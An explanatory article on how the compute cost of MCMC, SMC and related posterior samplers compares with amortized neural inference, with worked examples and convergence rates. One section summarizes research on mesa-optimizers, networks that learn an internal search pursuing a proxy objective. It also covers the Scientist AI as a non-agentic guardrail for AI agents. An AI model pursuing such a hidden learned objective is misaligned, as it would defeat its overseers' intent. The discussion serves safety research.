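# The compute cost of explicit posterior samplers compared with single-pass amortized inference

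## What is being compared, and why does AI safety come into it?

Bayesian inference is a method for working out how strongly to believe each of several explanations given the evidence. It starts from a prior, the probability of each explanation before seeing the data, and multiplies that by the likelihood, the probability of seeing such data if the explanation were true. Dividing these products by their total gives the posterior distribution. The total is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible explanation. A theory built from thirty yes-or-no statements has more than a billion versions, and for drug discovery, Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, cite an estimate of 10^60 feasible small molecules.

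So people approximate the posterior. One way is to write an explicit sampler, a program that moves through the explanations by fixed rules and starts over for each new question. Another is amortized inference, which trains a neural network on many inference problems in advance so that each new one takes only a forward pass (a single run of the input through the network) or a short generation. At query time the network usually needs far less compute. Some AI safety researchers still have a reason to prefer the sampler, because its search happens in code that people wrote and can read, while the network's computation is encoded in learned weights. Whether that reason justifies using a sampler in a real system depends on how much compute the sampler needs.

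### One data set, three explanations

Suppose the log of a greenhouse shows a run of sudden temperature drops at night. Someone may be leaving a vent open, the sensor may be faulty, or the heater may be failing. With invented numbers:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the log | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open vent | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Faulty sensor | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
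| Failing heater | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The fourth column is the unnormalized target. Its values are in the right proportions but add up to 0.20, so dividing them by 0.20 (the normalizing constant) gives the last column. Nobody needs a sampler for three explanations, but with a billion, one can no longer compute the total, only the product for any single explanation. Samplers can work with these individual products without knowing the total. Each time a program computes the product or its gradient at one point, it makes one target evaluation.

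Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a random walk whose long-run distribution is the target. In its simplest form, the Metropolis rule, the program proposes a jump to another explanation and divides the target value there by the value at the current one. It jumps with that probability, or with certainty if the ratio is above one. If the chain is at the open vent and the program proposes the faulty sensor, the ratio is 0.12/0.06 = 2, so the chain jumps. Next the program proposes the failing heater, with a ratio of 0.02/0.12, or one sixth. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.41, which is more than one sixth, so the chain stays at the faulty sensor and the program counts that explanation a second time. The unknown constant would appear in both the numerator and the denominator of every ratio, so it cancels.

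The chain settles on the posterior because, once it has spread out, moves between each pair of states are equally frequent in both directions, so the share of time it spends at each state stays constant. For example, it spends 60% of its time at the sensor, proposes the heater on half of those steps and accepts one proposal in six, so 5% of all steps are moves from the sensor to the heater. It spends 10% of its time at the heater, proposes the sensor on half of those steps and always accepts, so moves back to the sensor also make up 5% of all steps.

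Neighbouring steps of a chain resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent draws. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. Here the correlation between being at the sensor on one step and on the next is 1/6, and it shrinks by another factor of six with each further step. One plus twice the sum of those correlations is 1.4, and dividing 1,000 steps by 1.4 gives an ESS of about 714 for estimating the sensor's probability. Chains on large problems have a much lower ESS for the same number of steps, and they also need time to get near the target (the mixing time).

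Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) moves a population of particles instead of one walker. Suppose it draws ten particles from the prior: six vents, three sensors and one heater. It weights each by its likelihood, which is 0.1 for a vent, 0.4 for a sensor and 0.2 for the heater. The weights total 2.0, and the sensors account for 1.2 of that, the correct 60%. Because the weights are uneven, the ten particles provide less information than ten equally weighted ones. The usual estimate of effective sample size (ESS) is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, here 4/0.58, or about seven. The program then resamples, drawing ten new particles with replacement in proportion to weight. On average, this gives three vents, six sensors and one heater, all equally weighted.

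That was a single step from prior to posterior. On a large problem, such a step would leave nearly all the weight on a few particles. Practitioners therefore move through intermediate distributions, for instance by raising the likelihood to a power that increases slowly from 0 to 1. After each resampling, they also run a few MCMC steps to move duplicate particles to different values.

A network for the same job learns from simulated cases. The training program draws a cause from the prior, generates a log that fits it, feeds the log to the network and penalizes the network for putting low probability on the true cause. Over enough simulated logs, a network that outputs the posterior gets the lowest possible penalty. Given the real log, the trained network returns three numbers at once, perhaps 0.27, 0.64 and 0.09. There is no walk to inspect, and a second run returns the same three numbers,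 so running it longer does not reduce the error. Since three numbers can express the posterior exactly, the whole error here is an amortization gap, which comes from using one set of weights for every log instead of fitting the best answer to this one.

A network cannot output a separate probability for each of a billion theories, so for large spaces it generates an explanation piece by piece. GFlowNets (generative flow networks), the method that Jain and colleagues advocate, learn to build objects in steps so that each finished object appears with probability proportional to its unnormalized score. Training them requires evaluating this score but does not require correct examples.

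### What counts as cost

Target evaluations are the natural unit of compute for samplers. A Metropolis chain needs one new evaluation per step if the program stores the current value, and SMC needs about one per particle per stage, plus those in the extra MCMC moves. Amortized inference needs none at query time because it does that work during training, so counting only target evaluations makes it look more efficient than it is.

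Total arithmetic is a fairer comparison, and either method can need less of it. Suppose the likelihood comes from a neural network with a billion weights. At roughly two operations per weight, one evaluation takes about two billion operations, so a thousand-step chain takes about two trillion. A single pass through an amortized network of the same size takes about two billion. But if the likelihood is a one-line formula, a thousand evaluations may take fewer operations than one pass through a large network.

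Latency is the time a user waits, and it depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. The steps of a Markov chain must run in sequence, but a thousand SMC particles can go through a stage in parallel and, on enough hardware, finish in little more time than one particle would, while doing a thousand times the arithmetic. Energy use tracks the amount of arithmetic and data movement in memory more closely than it tracks elapsed time, so parallel hardware can reduce a sampler's latency without a comparable cut in its energy use.

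A sampler uses roughly the same amount of compute for every query, with some variation by difficulty, whereas a network uses a large amount in training and a small amount per query afterward. The network's average compute per answer therefore depends on how many queries it answers. Any ratio between the methods (called the overhead factor when the safer method is the numerator) also assumes that both do the same job. A fast answer that is off by a few points isn't equivalent to a slow one without that error, so comparisons have to hold error fixed, or measure compute per effective draw, before taking the ratio.

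### Why keep the search in the open?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out the worry behind the safety preference. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimizer, and the network it produces may be one too. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and nobody specified its objective. Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach doors" and "reach red things" earn the same score throughout training, and lead to different behavior only when the doors are blue.

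Why would training build a search at all, when it could build a table of good reflexes? Hubinger and colleagues answer with a toy model. A task comes in N varieties, each needing its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. It can spend f(x) of them on installing a procedure that does x bits of search at run time, and must spread the rest over all the varieties as ready-made tuning. Each variety then receives

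(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each bit of run-time search takes 50 bits to install. With 10 varieties, adding one bit of search removes 5 bits of tuning from each variety and gives each 1 bit back, so reflexes work better. With 100 varieties, it removes half a bit from each and gives 1 back, so the best policy is all search. A network that must return posteriors for hard questions of every kind looks more like the second case. Hubinger and colleagues note that the best chess, Go and Shogi programs they knew of combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search. They suggest that a plain network that played chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

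Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest hard-coding the optimization, so that people write the search algorithm and training supplies only the objective. The more of the search the hand-written algorithm does, the less a model gains from learning its own search in its weights. They say this "might" help, on theoretical grounds and without experiments. Their argument is also about optimization, and a posterior sampler is not quite an optimizer, because it deliberately spends time on unlikely explanations too. The reasoning still seems to apply, because in both cases a hand-written loop explores the candidates and a separate function scores them.

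It is less clear how strongly the argument applies to a network that answers in one pass. Hubinger and colleagues also expect limits on running time to discourage learned search, since such limits favour heuristics worked out during training, and a single forward pass is a very strict limit. Memory loosens that limit, so by that reasoning the concern should be greater for networks that produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer than for one that turns a temperature log into three numbers. However, they also argue that if learned search does arise under tight limits, it is more likely to pursue an easily computed proxy for the intended objective.

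An outer loop also guarantees less than it appears to, because only the loop itself is readable code, and both the target and the proposals may come from learned networks. Suppose a network supplies the likelihoods for the greenhouse and gives the faulty sensor 0.04 instead of the correct 0.4. The products become 0.06, 0.012 and 0.02. A Metropolis chain will then converge on 65% for the vent, 13% for the sensor and 22% for the heater, even though every step in its record will be correct. If the network has learned a search with its own objective, the loop runs that search once per evaluation. Hubinger and colleagues concede a version of this point, that a hard-coded search does not by itself guarantee alignment because a learned model of the objective remains underdetermined away from the training data.

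Learned proposals are less dangerous, at least in principle. As long as the acceptance rule corrects for the proposer's bias and the sampler can reach every explanation, its long-run distribution is still the target. But runs are finite, and a proposer that almost never proposes the heater can keep it out of the answer in any run of practical length.

### What the Scientist AI does instead

The best-known safety proposal built on Bayesian posteriors is the Scientist AI of Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals, and that could, among other uses, act as a guardrail on AI agents. Its world model generates causal theories, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability,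 with a prior that halves for every extra bit needed to write a theory down. Its inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. If the three greenhouse explanations put the chance of another drop tonight at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the averaged answer is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45. Averaging is attractive for questions about harm because an unlikely but alarming theory still affects the answer, as the failing heater does here with a probability of only one in ten.

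Bengio's *AI Scientists* earlier outlined much the same division, in which one network samples theories and a second, trained using only the first, answers questions.

Bengio and his 2025 co-authors considered MCMC for the inference machine but rejected it because such methods "can be very slow and inaccurate", in particular because chains have trouble moving between modes, the separate regions where probability is high. Training a network instead does most of the computation once, in advance. They add that a network may generalize to combinations of variables it has not seen, which a chain starting from nothing cannot do. In the earlier *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu class MCMC as brute-force search and compare unamortized inference to a scientist who skips school and works out every answer from scratch.

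These reasons concern speed and accuracy, not whether anyone can read the search. The safety case relies instead on a training objective that is fixed in advance, takes no feedback from the outside world and has one correct solution. It also includes the argument that an inference network is always short of compute, so a hidden plan would use up capacity and make some predictions worse. That fits the expectation of Hubinger and colleagues that tight limits discourage learned search, though their caveat about proxies that take little compute also applies. According to the 2025 paper, researchers have so far tried these training methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks far smaller than frontier models.

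Bengio and his co-authors also allow more than a single pass, with extra computation at run time like the tree search in the Go program AlphaGo or the chains of thought in recent language models. A trained generator would produce explanations, arguments or proofs for the question, and the system would use them to refine its first estimate. Bengio and his co-authors expect this to help against prompts designed to fool the system, too. Even with a hand-written sampler over theories, the calculation would still involve neural networks, since they expect that in practice the inference machine may itself have to estimate the likelihood of the data under each theory. *AI and World Models* (2026) also interprets Bengio's short-term plans as using neural networks for both parts. So the leading proposal in this family does not keep all of its iteration outside the network.

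Newer versions of the Scientist AI design put more weight on checking what the generator produces. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from LawZero, which is building the system, describes a generator that explores hypotheses and a neutral estimator that judges them. Only the estimator has to be trustworthy, as when a limited but reliable verifier checks a powerful prover's claims. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave the estimator, now called the Predictor, two modes. It can answer directly, or it can average over a small set of statements that a second trained network, the Explainer, has proposed for the query. The average is ordinary Monte Carlo, but the Predictor itself evaluates whether the proposed statements are true. A surrounding layer of explicit, auditable code calls the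 Predictor, supplies whatever agency the system needs and decides which answers to release, but the averaging counts as part of the Predictor.

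## How does a sampler's running time grow with dimension when the posterior has one peak?

Bengio and his co-authors rejected MCMC largely because chains have trouble moving between modes. A posterior with one peak doesn't have this problem, so it is the easiest case for an explicit sampler. The remaining difficulty is the dimension d, the number of unknown quantities. A regression with 100 coefficients has d = 100, and a Bayesian neural network can have d in the millions. When the posterior is smooth and has one peak, the number of target evaluations the better samplers need grows much more slowly than d. The guarantees are weaker when the starting point is poor, and most of them do not apply to posteriors over programs or graphs.

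### Mixing time, condition number and warm starts

To judge whether a chain is close to its target, theorists often use total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the greenhouse example, the network answered 0.27, 0.64 and 0.09 where the true posterior was 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The largest gap is the 0.04 for the faulty sensor, so the distance is 0.04. The mixing time is the smallest number of steps that brings the chain within a chosen distance ε:

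t(ε) = min { n : TV(μₙ, π) ≤ ε },

where μₙ is the distribution of the chain's state after n steps and π is the target. If the Metropolis chain for the greenhouse starts at the open vent, its distance from the posterior is 0.7 before the first step, 0.1 after one step and about 0.02 after two. Its mixing time for ε = 0.05 is therefore two steps.

For continuous unknowns, the target density can be written as proportional to exp(−f(x)), so that f is low where probability is high. In *Minimax Mixing Time of the Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm for Log-Concave Sampling*, Wu, Schmidler and Chen (2021) study targets for which the curvature of f lies between two positive constants, m and L, at every point and in every direction. These strongly log-concave targets have exactly one peak. The condition number is κ = L/m. For a Gaussian, it is the squared ratio of the largest standard deviation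 to the smallest.

Suppose a Gaussian posterior has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, so κ = (10/0.1)² = 10,000. Steps much longer than 0.1 usually overshoot the peak in the narrow direction, and the sampler rejects them. With steps of 0.1, crossing the peak in the wide direction means covering a distance of about 100 steps. A random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so it needs about 100² steps, which is κ. A sampler that kept going in one direction would need about 100, which is √κ. Practitioners often rescale the coordinates to make κ smaller, but this requires some estimate of the peak's shape.

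Running time also depends on the starting distribution. A starting distribution is M-warm if it gives no event more than M times the probability that the target gives it, and theorists call the start warm when M stays modest as d grows. A natural choice is a Gaussian centred on the peak with variance 1/L, but Wu and colleagues note that its M can be as large as κ^(d/2). With κ = 2 and d = 100, that is 2^50, or about 10^15. Starting at the top of the peak can be a problem because in high dimensions almost none of the target's probability is there. For example, a standard Gaussian with d = 10,000 has nearly all its probability in a thin shell about 100 units from the centre.

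### Why the steps have to shrink

Random-walk Metropolis proposes a new point by adding noise of size δ to every coordinate. On a standard Gaussian, the logarithm of the target is −|x|²/2, so moving from x to x + δz changes it by

−δ(x·z) − δ²|z|²/2.

Both |x|² and |z|² are close to d, so the second term lowers the log density by about δ²d/2, and the first adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about δ√d. With d = 100 and δ = 1, the average change is −50 and the sampler accepts fewer than one proposal in a million. With δ = 0.24, the average change is about −2.9 and it accepts roughly 23%. To keep that rate as d grows, δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d. Moving a distance of order one in each coordinate takes about 1/δ² steps, so the number of steps grows in proportion to d.

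Samplers that use the gradient of f can take longer steps. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) moves the proposal toward higher probability by an amount proportional to the gradient, then adds noise. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives the point a random momentum and simulates its motion over the surface f, like a frictionless particle. Exact motion would conserve energy, so the sampler would accept every proposal. A computer simulates the motion in short steps, which introduces an energy error, and an accept-or-reject test corrects for it.

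The same reasoning gives the growth rate for all three samplers. Each coordinate contributes an error of order δ, the step size, raised to some power. These errors largely cancel, so their sum grows like √d times a single error, and δ must be small enough to keep that sum at order one. A MALA step has an error of order δ³ per coordinate, so δ shrinks like d^(−1/6), and a random walk with steps of that size needs 1/δ² = d^(1/3) of them. For an HMC path of fixed length, Beskos, Pillai and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm*, derive an error of order δ² per coordinate, so δ shrinks like d^(−1/4). One path crosses the peak without doubling back, so it takes 1/δ = d^(1/4) gradient evaluations.

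| Sampler | Error per coordinate | Evaluations, up to a constant | d = 100 | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk Metropolis | δ | d | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| MALA | δ³ | d^(1/3) | 4.6 | 22 | 100 |
| HMC | δ² | d^(1/4) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |

The unknown constants differ between samplers, so only the growth along each row is meaningful. Gelman, Gilks and Roberts (1997) derived the d rate in *Weak convergence and optimal scaling of random walk Metropolis algorithms*, and Roberts and Rosenthal derived the d^(1/3) rate a year later. These analyses also give the most efficient acceptance rates: 0.234 for random-walk Metropolis, 0.574 for MALA and 0.651 for HMC. A random-walk sampler that accepts 90% of its proposals therefore takes steps that are too short.

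Each gradient also takes more computation as d grows. In a regression with n observations and d coefficients, one gradient takes about 2 × n × d multiplications. Going from 100 coefficients to a million multiplies the arithmetic per gradient by 10,000 and, with HMC, the number of gradients by ten, so total arithmetic rises by a factor of 100,000. Estimating the gradient from a random subset of the data takes less computation but adds noise. Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2026) prove in *High-Accuracy Log-Concave Sampling with Stochastic Queries* that a sampler can still reach high accuracy despite such noise, using a modest number of queries, provided large errors are rare enough.

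The classical rates rest on strong assumptions: the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, the density is very smooth, and the chain has already reached its target distribution. The rates therefore describe the time needed to move around the peak and leave out the time needed to get there. Schmon and Gagnon (2021), in *Optimal scaling of random walk Metropolis algorithms using Bayesian large-sample asymptotics*, call the independence assumption restrictive and instead derive tuning results for random-walk Metropolis from the limit of large data sets.

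### Bounds that hold for every well-shaped peak

Chewi, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal dimension dependence of the Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm*, asked whether the d^(1/3) scaling holds without those assumptions. They proved that it does for the standard Gaussian at finite d. But the proof uses cancellations specific to the Gaussian, and for any d they could construct another smooth target, also with independent coordinates, on which MALA needs shorter steps. In the worst case over strongly log-concave targets with a given condition number κ, MALA's mixing time from a warm start grows like √d. Wu and colleagues then improved the dependence on κ and proved a matching lower bound, so the worst-case mixing time is of order κ√d, up to logarithmic factors.

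Without a warm start, the number of steps rises to order κd. With κ = 100 and d = 10,000, that is a million steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Altschuler and Chewi (2023) explain in *Faster high-accuracy log-concave sampling via algorithmic warm starts* that the longer steps behind the √d rate work well from typical points of the target, but in some very rare regions the sampler rejects almost every proposal and can stay stuck for an exponentially long time. A warm start makes the sampler very unlikely to begin in those regions. Without one, it might start there, so it has to take shorter steps to avoid getting stuck.

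Altschuler and Chewi avoid the problem by running two samplers in sequence. The first is a version of Langevin dynamics with momentum and no accept-or-reject test. It cannot get stuck through rejections, but its long-run distribution is slightly wrong. After about √d evaluations, for fixed κ, it is close enough to serve as a warm start, and MALA removes the remaining error. With further tools to improve the dependence on κ, the whole procedure takes on the order of κ√d evaluations. This matters in practice because a new posterior does not come with a warm start.

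These bounds can also overstate the difficulty by using the full dimension. Chen and Gatmiry (2023), in *A Simple Proof of the Mixing of Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm*, replace Ld, where L is the largest curvature and d is the dimension, with a bound on the sum of the curvatures over all directions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 directions have curvature L and the others have a thousandth of that. The sum is then about 110L, while Ld is 10,000L. The running-time bound scales with the square root of this quantity, so it falls by a factor of nearly ten. Posteriors in which the data determine only a few combinations of parameters may have curvatures like these.

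### Faster samplers in 2026

Optimization algorithms with momentum need about √κ steps where plain gradient descent needs κ. When Altschuler and Chewi wrote, it was an open question whether samplers could get the same speed-up while keeping a good dependence on d. Several groups made rapid progress on this question in 2026. In *Accelerated High-Accuracy Sampling from a Warm Start*, Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2026) describe a sampler that needs about √κ·d^(1/4) gradient evaluations from a warm start. They found the algorithm and its first analysis in exchanges with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, then reworked the proofs themselves.

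Their method starts from the proximal sampler, which alternates between adding Gaussian noise to the current point and drawing a new point conditional on the noisy one. If the noise is small enough, the conditional distribution has a condition number of at most 2, however ill-conditioned the original peak is. Smaller noise makes each draw easier, but the sampler then needs more of them. Chen and colleagues replace the independent redraws with a particle that follows curved paths and occasionally bounces off the slope of f. The particle partly keeps its direction between rounds, which provides the momentum.

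With κ = 100 and d = 10,000, the recent orders compare as follows, again without constants and logarithms:

| Task | Order of gradient evaluations | Value |
|---|---|---|
| MALA from a poor start | κd | 1,000,000 |
| MALA from a warm start | κ√d | 10,000 |
| Sampler based on exact simulation of diffusions | κ^(2/3)·d^(1/3) | 464 |
| Proximal bouncy particle sampler from a warm start | √κ·d^(1/4) | 100 |
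| Computing a warm start for the sampler above | κ^(7/6)·d^(1/6) | 1,000 |

The third row comes from *Exact simulation of diffusions and improved algorithms for log-concave sampling* (2026), combined with related work on momentum. Chen and colleagues promise a proof of the result in the last row in a companion paper. If the proof holds, finding the starting point takes ten times as many evaluations here as sampling from it, and the total is closer to 1,100 than to 100. *Reflected Proximal Dynamics for Accelerated High-Accuracy Log-Concave Sampling* (2026) reaches the same √κ·d^(1/4) rate with a different construction. These are all worst-case bounds, and the constants they omit could change the ranking on a real posterior.

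*Subpolynomial-Query Proximal Sampling Beyond Log-Concavity* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, states that for every fixed power ν > 0 there is a sampler that needs at most C·d^ν gradient evaluations, where C depends only on ν. The target must have curvature between 1 and 2, the sampler must be given the peak's location, and the guaranteed total variation distance is 1/10. With a small enough ν, this bound is lower than d^(1/4), or any other fixed positive power of d, once d is large enough. But C may grow very large as ν shrinks, and the theorem sets no limit on the computation between evaluations. A lot of extra computation could be worthwhile if each evaluation runs a billion-weight network, but it could take up most of the running time if the likelihood is a one-line formula.

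*Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Zhou and Suzuki, 2026) shows that no algorithm can entirely remove the dependence on dimension. For κ = 2 and an error of 1/10, every sampler needs at least exp(c·(ln d)^(1/3)) evaluations on some target, for some constant c, and this bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of ln d. Gaussian targets need only about ln d evaluations, and the number needed to find the peak of a strongly log-concave target does not depend on d. The proof hides a random high-degree polynomial in the target, so that each evaluation reveals only a few of the polynomial's coefficients. A test based on this polynomial accepts true samples but almost always rejects the output of an algorithm that has made too few evaluations.

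The lower bound is tiny at practical dimensions. With c = 1, it is about 11 evaluations at d = 1,000,000, where ln d is about 14. So we can infer little from it about the running time of any real sampler, and it doesn't rule out algorithms much faster than MALA.

Some targets that are not log-concave remain manageable. Guo and colleagues extend OpenAI's method to targets that satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, which allows saddle points and several local peaks but limits the severity of the bottlenecks between them. Here κ uses the inequality's constant in place of the smallest curvature, and the number of evaluations grows roughly in proportion to κ. Zhou and Suzuki prove that this wider class requires linear growth in κ, so momentum cannot reduce it to √κ. In *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, He and Zhang (2025) give a lower bound exponential in d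 for targets with no such condition, including some with widely separated modes.

### Weighted samples

Importance sampling uses a single weighting step, like the one from prior to posterior in the greenhouse example. How badly the weights collapse onto a few draws depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is the average, under the target, of the logarithm of the ratio of the target density to the density that the draws came from. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (2018) that importance sampling needs roughly exp(D) samples, provided this logarithm stays close to its average.

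Take a standard Gaussian prior and data that halve the standard deviation of every coordinate. The divergence per coordinate is

½(¼ − 1 + ln 4) = 0.318,

and independent coordinates add up, so D = 0.318d. Ten coordinates need about 24 samples. A hundred need about 65 trillion, even though the prior and the posterior are both simple single peaks with the same centre.

The intermediate stages of SMC prevent this collapse. Suppose SMC narrows the same 100-dimensional Gaussian in ten equal steps, each reducing the variance by about 13%. The divergence at each stage is then 0.46, and about 43% of the effective sample size remains after weighting. The divergence of a small change is roughly proportional to the square of its size, so the ten stages have a total divergence of about 4.6, compared with 31.8 for the single jump.

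In *On the Stability of Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in High Dimensions* (2014), Beskos, Crisan and Jasra proved a general version for targets with independent, identically distributed coordinates. With N particles and about d stages, the ESS does not collapse as d grows, and the total computation is proportional to N·d², or ten million units of work for 1,000 particles and d = 100. The theorem also requires MCMC moves that mix well at every stage, though each stage's moves begin with particles already close to their target.

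### Programs, graphs and trees

The gradient-based results do not cover the Scientist AI proposal's central posterior, a distribution over causal theories. Programs and sentences are discrete, so they have no gradient. A sampler can still change one piece at a time and apply the Metropolis rule, but its speed depends on how the pieces interact and which changes it proposes.

Sampling can be fast even when the number of possible theories is huge. Suppose a theory has 30 yes-or-no statements, which gives about a billion versions, and the statements are independent under the posterior. A sampler that repeatedly picks a statement at random and redraws it from its correct probability has reached the posterior exactly once it has redrawn every statement at least once. The probability that it has missed at least one after t steps is at most 30·exp(−t/30). After 240 steps this bound is about 1%,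 and the total variation distance from the posterior is no larger.

Dependence between statements can make sampling much slower. Suppose two statements only make sense together, so the posterior gives probability 0.4995 to both being true, 0.4995 to both being false, and 0.0005 to each mixed case. A Metropolis sampler that flips one statement at a time accepts a move into a mixed case about once in 1,000 tries. Half of those moves lead back to the starting state, so a full crossing takes about 2,000 steps on average. A proposal that flips both statements at once crosses in one step. Programs have many such dependencies. For example, renaming a variable in one line breaks every other line that uses it. Someone has to design suitable moves for each kind of hypothesis or train a network to propose them.

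Theorists know more about Bayesian networks, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10^18 such graphs. In *Complexity Analysis of Bayesian Learning of High-Dimensional DAG Models and Their Equivalence Classes* (2023), Zhou and Chang studied a random-walk sampler that treats graphs implying the same conditional independences as a single state. They proved that its mixing time grows only polynomially with the number of variables and observations. Their assumptions include a sparse true graph and data strong enough to identify it, so the theorem applies when the posterior concentrates on one answer. It gives less assurance of fast mixing when the evidence is weak, which is when a spread of hypotheses would be most useful.

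How quickly a sampler mixes over phylogenetic trees, which describe how species descend from common ancestors, depends heavily on the data. For 20 species, there are about 2 × 10^20 possible unrooted trees. Aldous, in *Mixing Time for a Markov Chain on Cladograms* (2000), studied a chain that detaches a random leaf and reattaches it elsewhere, with every tree equally likely. For n species, its mixing time is at least of order n² and at most of order n³, so again the number of trees alone does not make mixing slow. With real data, the target is no longer uniform. Štefankovič and Vigoda (2011) proved that a chain that moves whole branches mixes fast when ample data come from a single tree of closely related species. Mossel and Vigoda, in *Phylogenetic MCMC Algorithms Are Misleading on Mixtures of Trees* (2005), showed that when the data come from an equal mixture of two trees, the mixing time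 of many common chains grows exponentially with the number of genetic sites. Yet plots of the likelihood look as though the chain has quickly settled on one tree.

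## What happens when the posterior has many separated peaks?

A sampler that moves in small steps handles a single smooth peak well, but it can take an extremely long time to get from one peak to another. The simplest example has one unknown and a target made of two equal Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −a and +a. Halfway between them, the density is 2·exp(−a²/2) times its value at either peak. A chain with short steps has to pass through this valley to change peaks, and it visits each place in proportion to the density there. The number of steps between crossings therefore grows roughly as

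exp(a²/2).

For a = 4 this is about 3,000 steps, and for a = 6 it is about 66 million. Until the chain crosses, its output looks like a good sample from one Gaussian, and for a = 6 its average is near 6 when the true average is 0.

An occasional jump of length 12 would solve the problem if there were one unknown, but with 100 unknowns, a jump of the right length in a random direction almost never lands near the other peak.

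### Why rival theories form separate peaks

Two theories can both fit the data while everything between them contradicts it. Suppose the greenhouse log has one reading every 12 hours, and every reading shows a drop in temperature. A cause that recurs every 12 hours explains this, and so does one that recurs every 6. A cause that recurs every 9 hours would produce drops at hours 0, 9, 18, 27 and 36, so it can't explain the drops at hours 12 and 24. A chain that changes the period a little at a time has to pass through periods like 9 hours to get from 12 to 6.

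More data makes the valley between peaks deeper. If a theory in the valley makes each reading half as probable as the two good theories do, 26 readings lower its likelihood relative to theirs by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. This is roughly as deep as the valley between the two Gaussians at a = 6. Adding genetic sites also deepens the valley in Mossel and Vigoda's mixtures of trees.

Much of the theory is stated for a target proportional to exp(−U(x)/ε), where U is called the energy and ε the temperature, as in physics. For a posterior with a nearly flat prior, U is roughly the average misfit per reading and ε is one divided by the number of readings, so a cold target is a posterior with a lot of data.

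### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering runs several chains at once, each on a version of the target flattened to a different degree. If π₀ is the prior and L the likelihood, chain i samples from a distribution proportional to

L(x)^βᵢ · π₀(x), with 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_N = 1.

The chain at β = 0 samples the prior, usually by drawing from it directly, and the chain at β = 1 samples the posterior. Lowering β lowers the barrier between peaks, and the crossing time falls exponentially with the barrier's height. With a = 6 and a nearly flat prior, the crossing time is about 66 million steps at β = 1, 8,000 at β = 0.5, 90 at β = 0.25 and 6 at β = 0.1.

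After each round of ordinary MCMC moves, the program proposes to swap the states of neighbouring chains. Let V(x) = −log L(x), which is low for explanations that fit well. The program accepts a swap between chains i and i+1 with probability

min{1, exp[(βᵢ₊₁ − βᵢ)(V(xᵢ₊₁) − V(xᵢ))]}.

Suppose the chain at β = 1 is at a point with V = 2 and the chain at β = 0.5 is at a point with V = 1. The exponent is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, which is positive, so the program always swaps the two points. If the chain at β = 0.5 is instead at a point with V = 5, the exponent is −1.5 and the program swaps them about 22% of the time. This rule leaves every chain's long-run distribution unchanged.

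A round trip happens when a state travels from the prior up to the posterior (β = 1) and back. Each time a state reaches β = 1, the posterior chain receives a state that began as a fresh draw from the prior, regardless of which peak the chain occupied before. *Non-Reversible Parallel Tempering* (Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues, 2019) reported a correlation of 0.81 between the number of round trips per unit of compute and the effective sample size on a small model of magnetism.

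The order of the swaps strongly affects this rate. Swaps on the even-numbered pairs can all run at once, and so can swaps on the odd-numbered pairs. If the program picks even or odd at random each time, a state moves up and down the ladder in a random walk and needs on the order of N² attempts to climb N levels. If the program strictly alternates, a state keeps moving in the same direction until a swap fails or it reaches an end of the ladder. Syed and colleagues compare this to a conveyor belt. The alternating scheme is called non-reversible because the motion would look different run backwards.

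They derive both rates. Let r be the rejection probability for each neighbouring pair and E the sum of r/(1 − r) over all pairs. The number of round trips per scan, where one scan updates every chain once, is

1/(2N + 2E) with random swaps and 1/(2 + 2E) with alternating swaps.

On a fine ladder, the rejection probabilities add up to a constant Λ, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. With Λ = 4 divided evenly among the pairs, the formulas give:

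| N | Round trips per 1,000 scans, random swaps | Round trips per 1,000 scans, alternating swaps | Chain updates per round trip, alternating swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31 | 56 | 162 |
| 30 | 14 | 89 | 348 |
| 100 | 5 | 97 | 1,044 |

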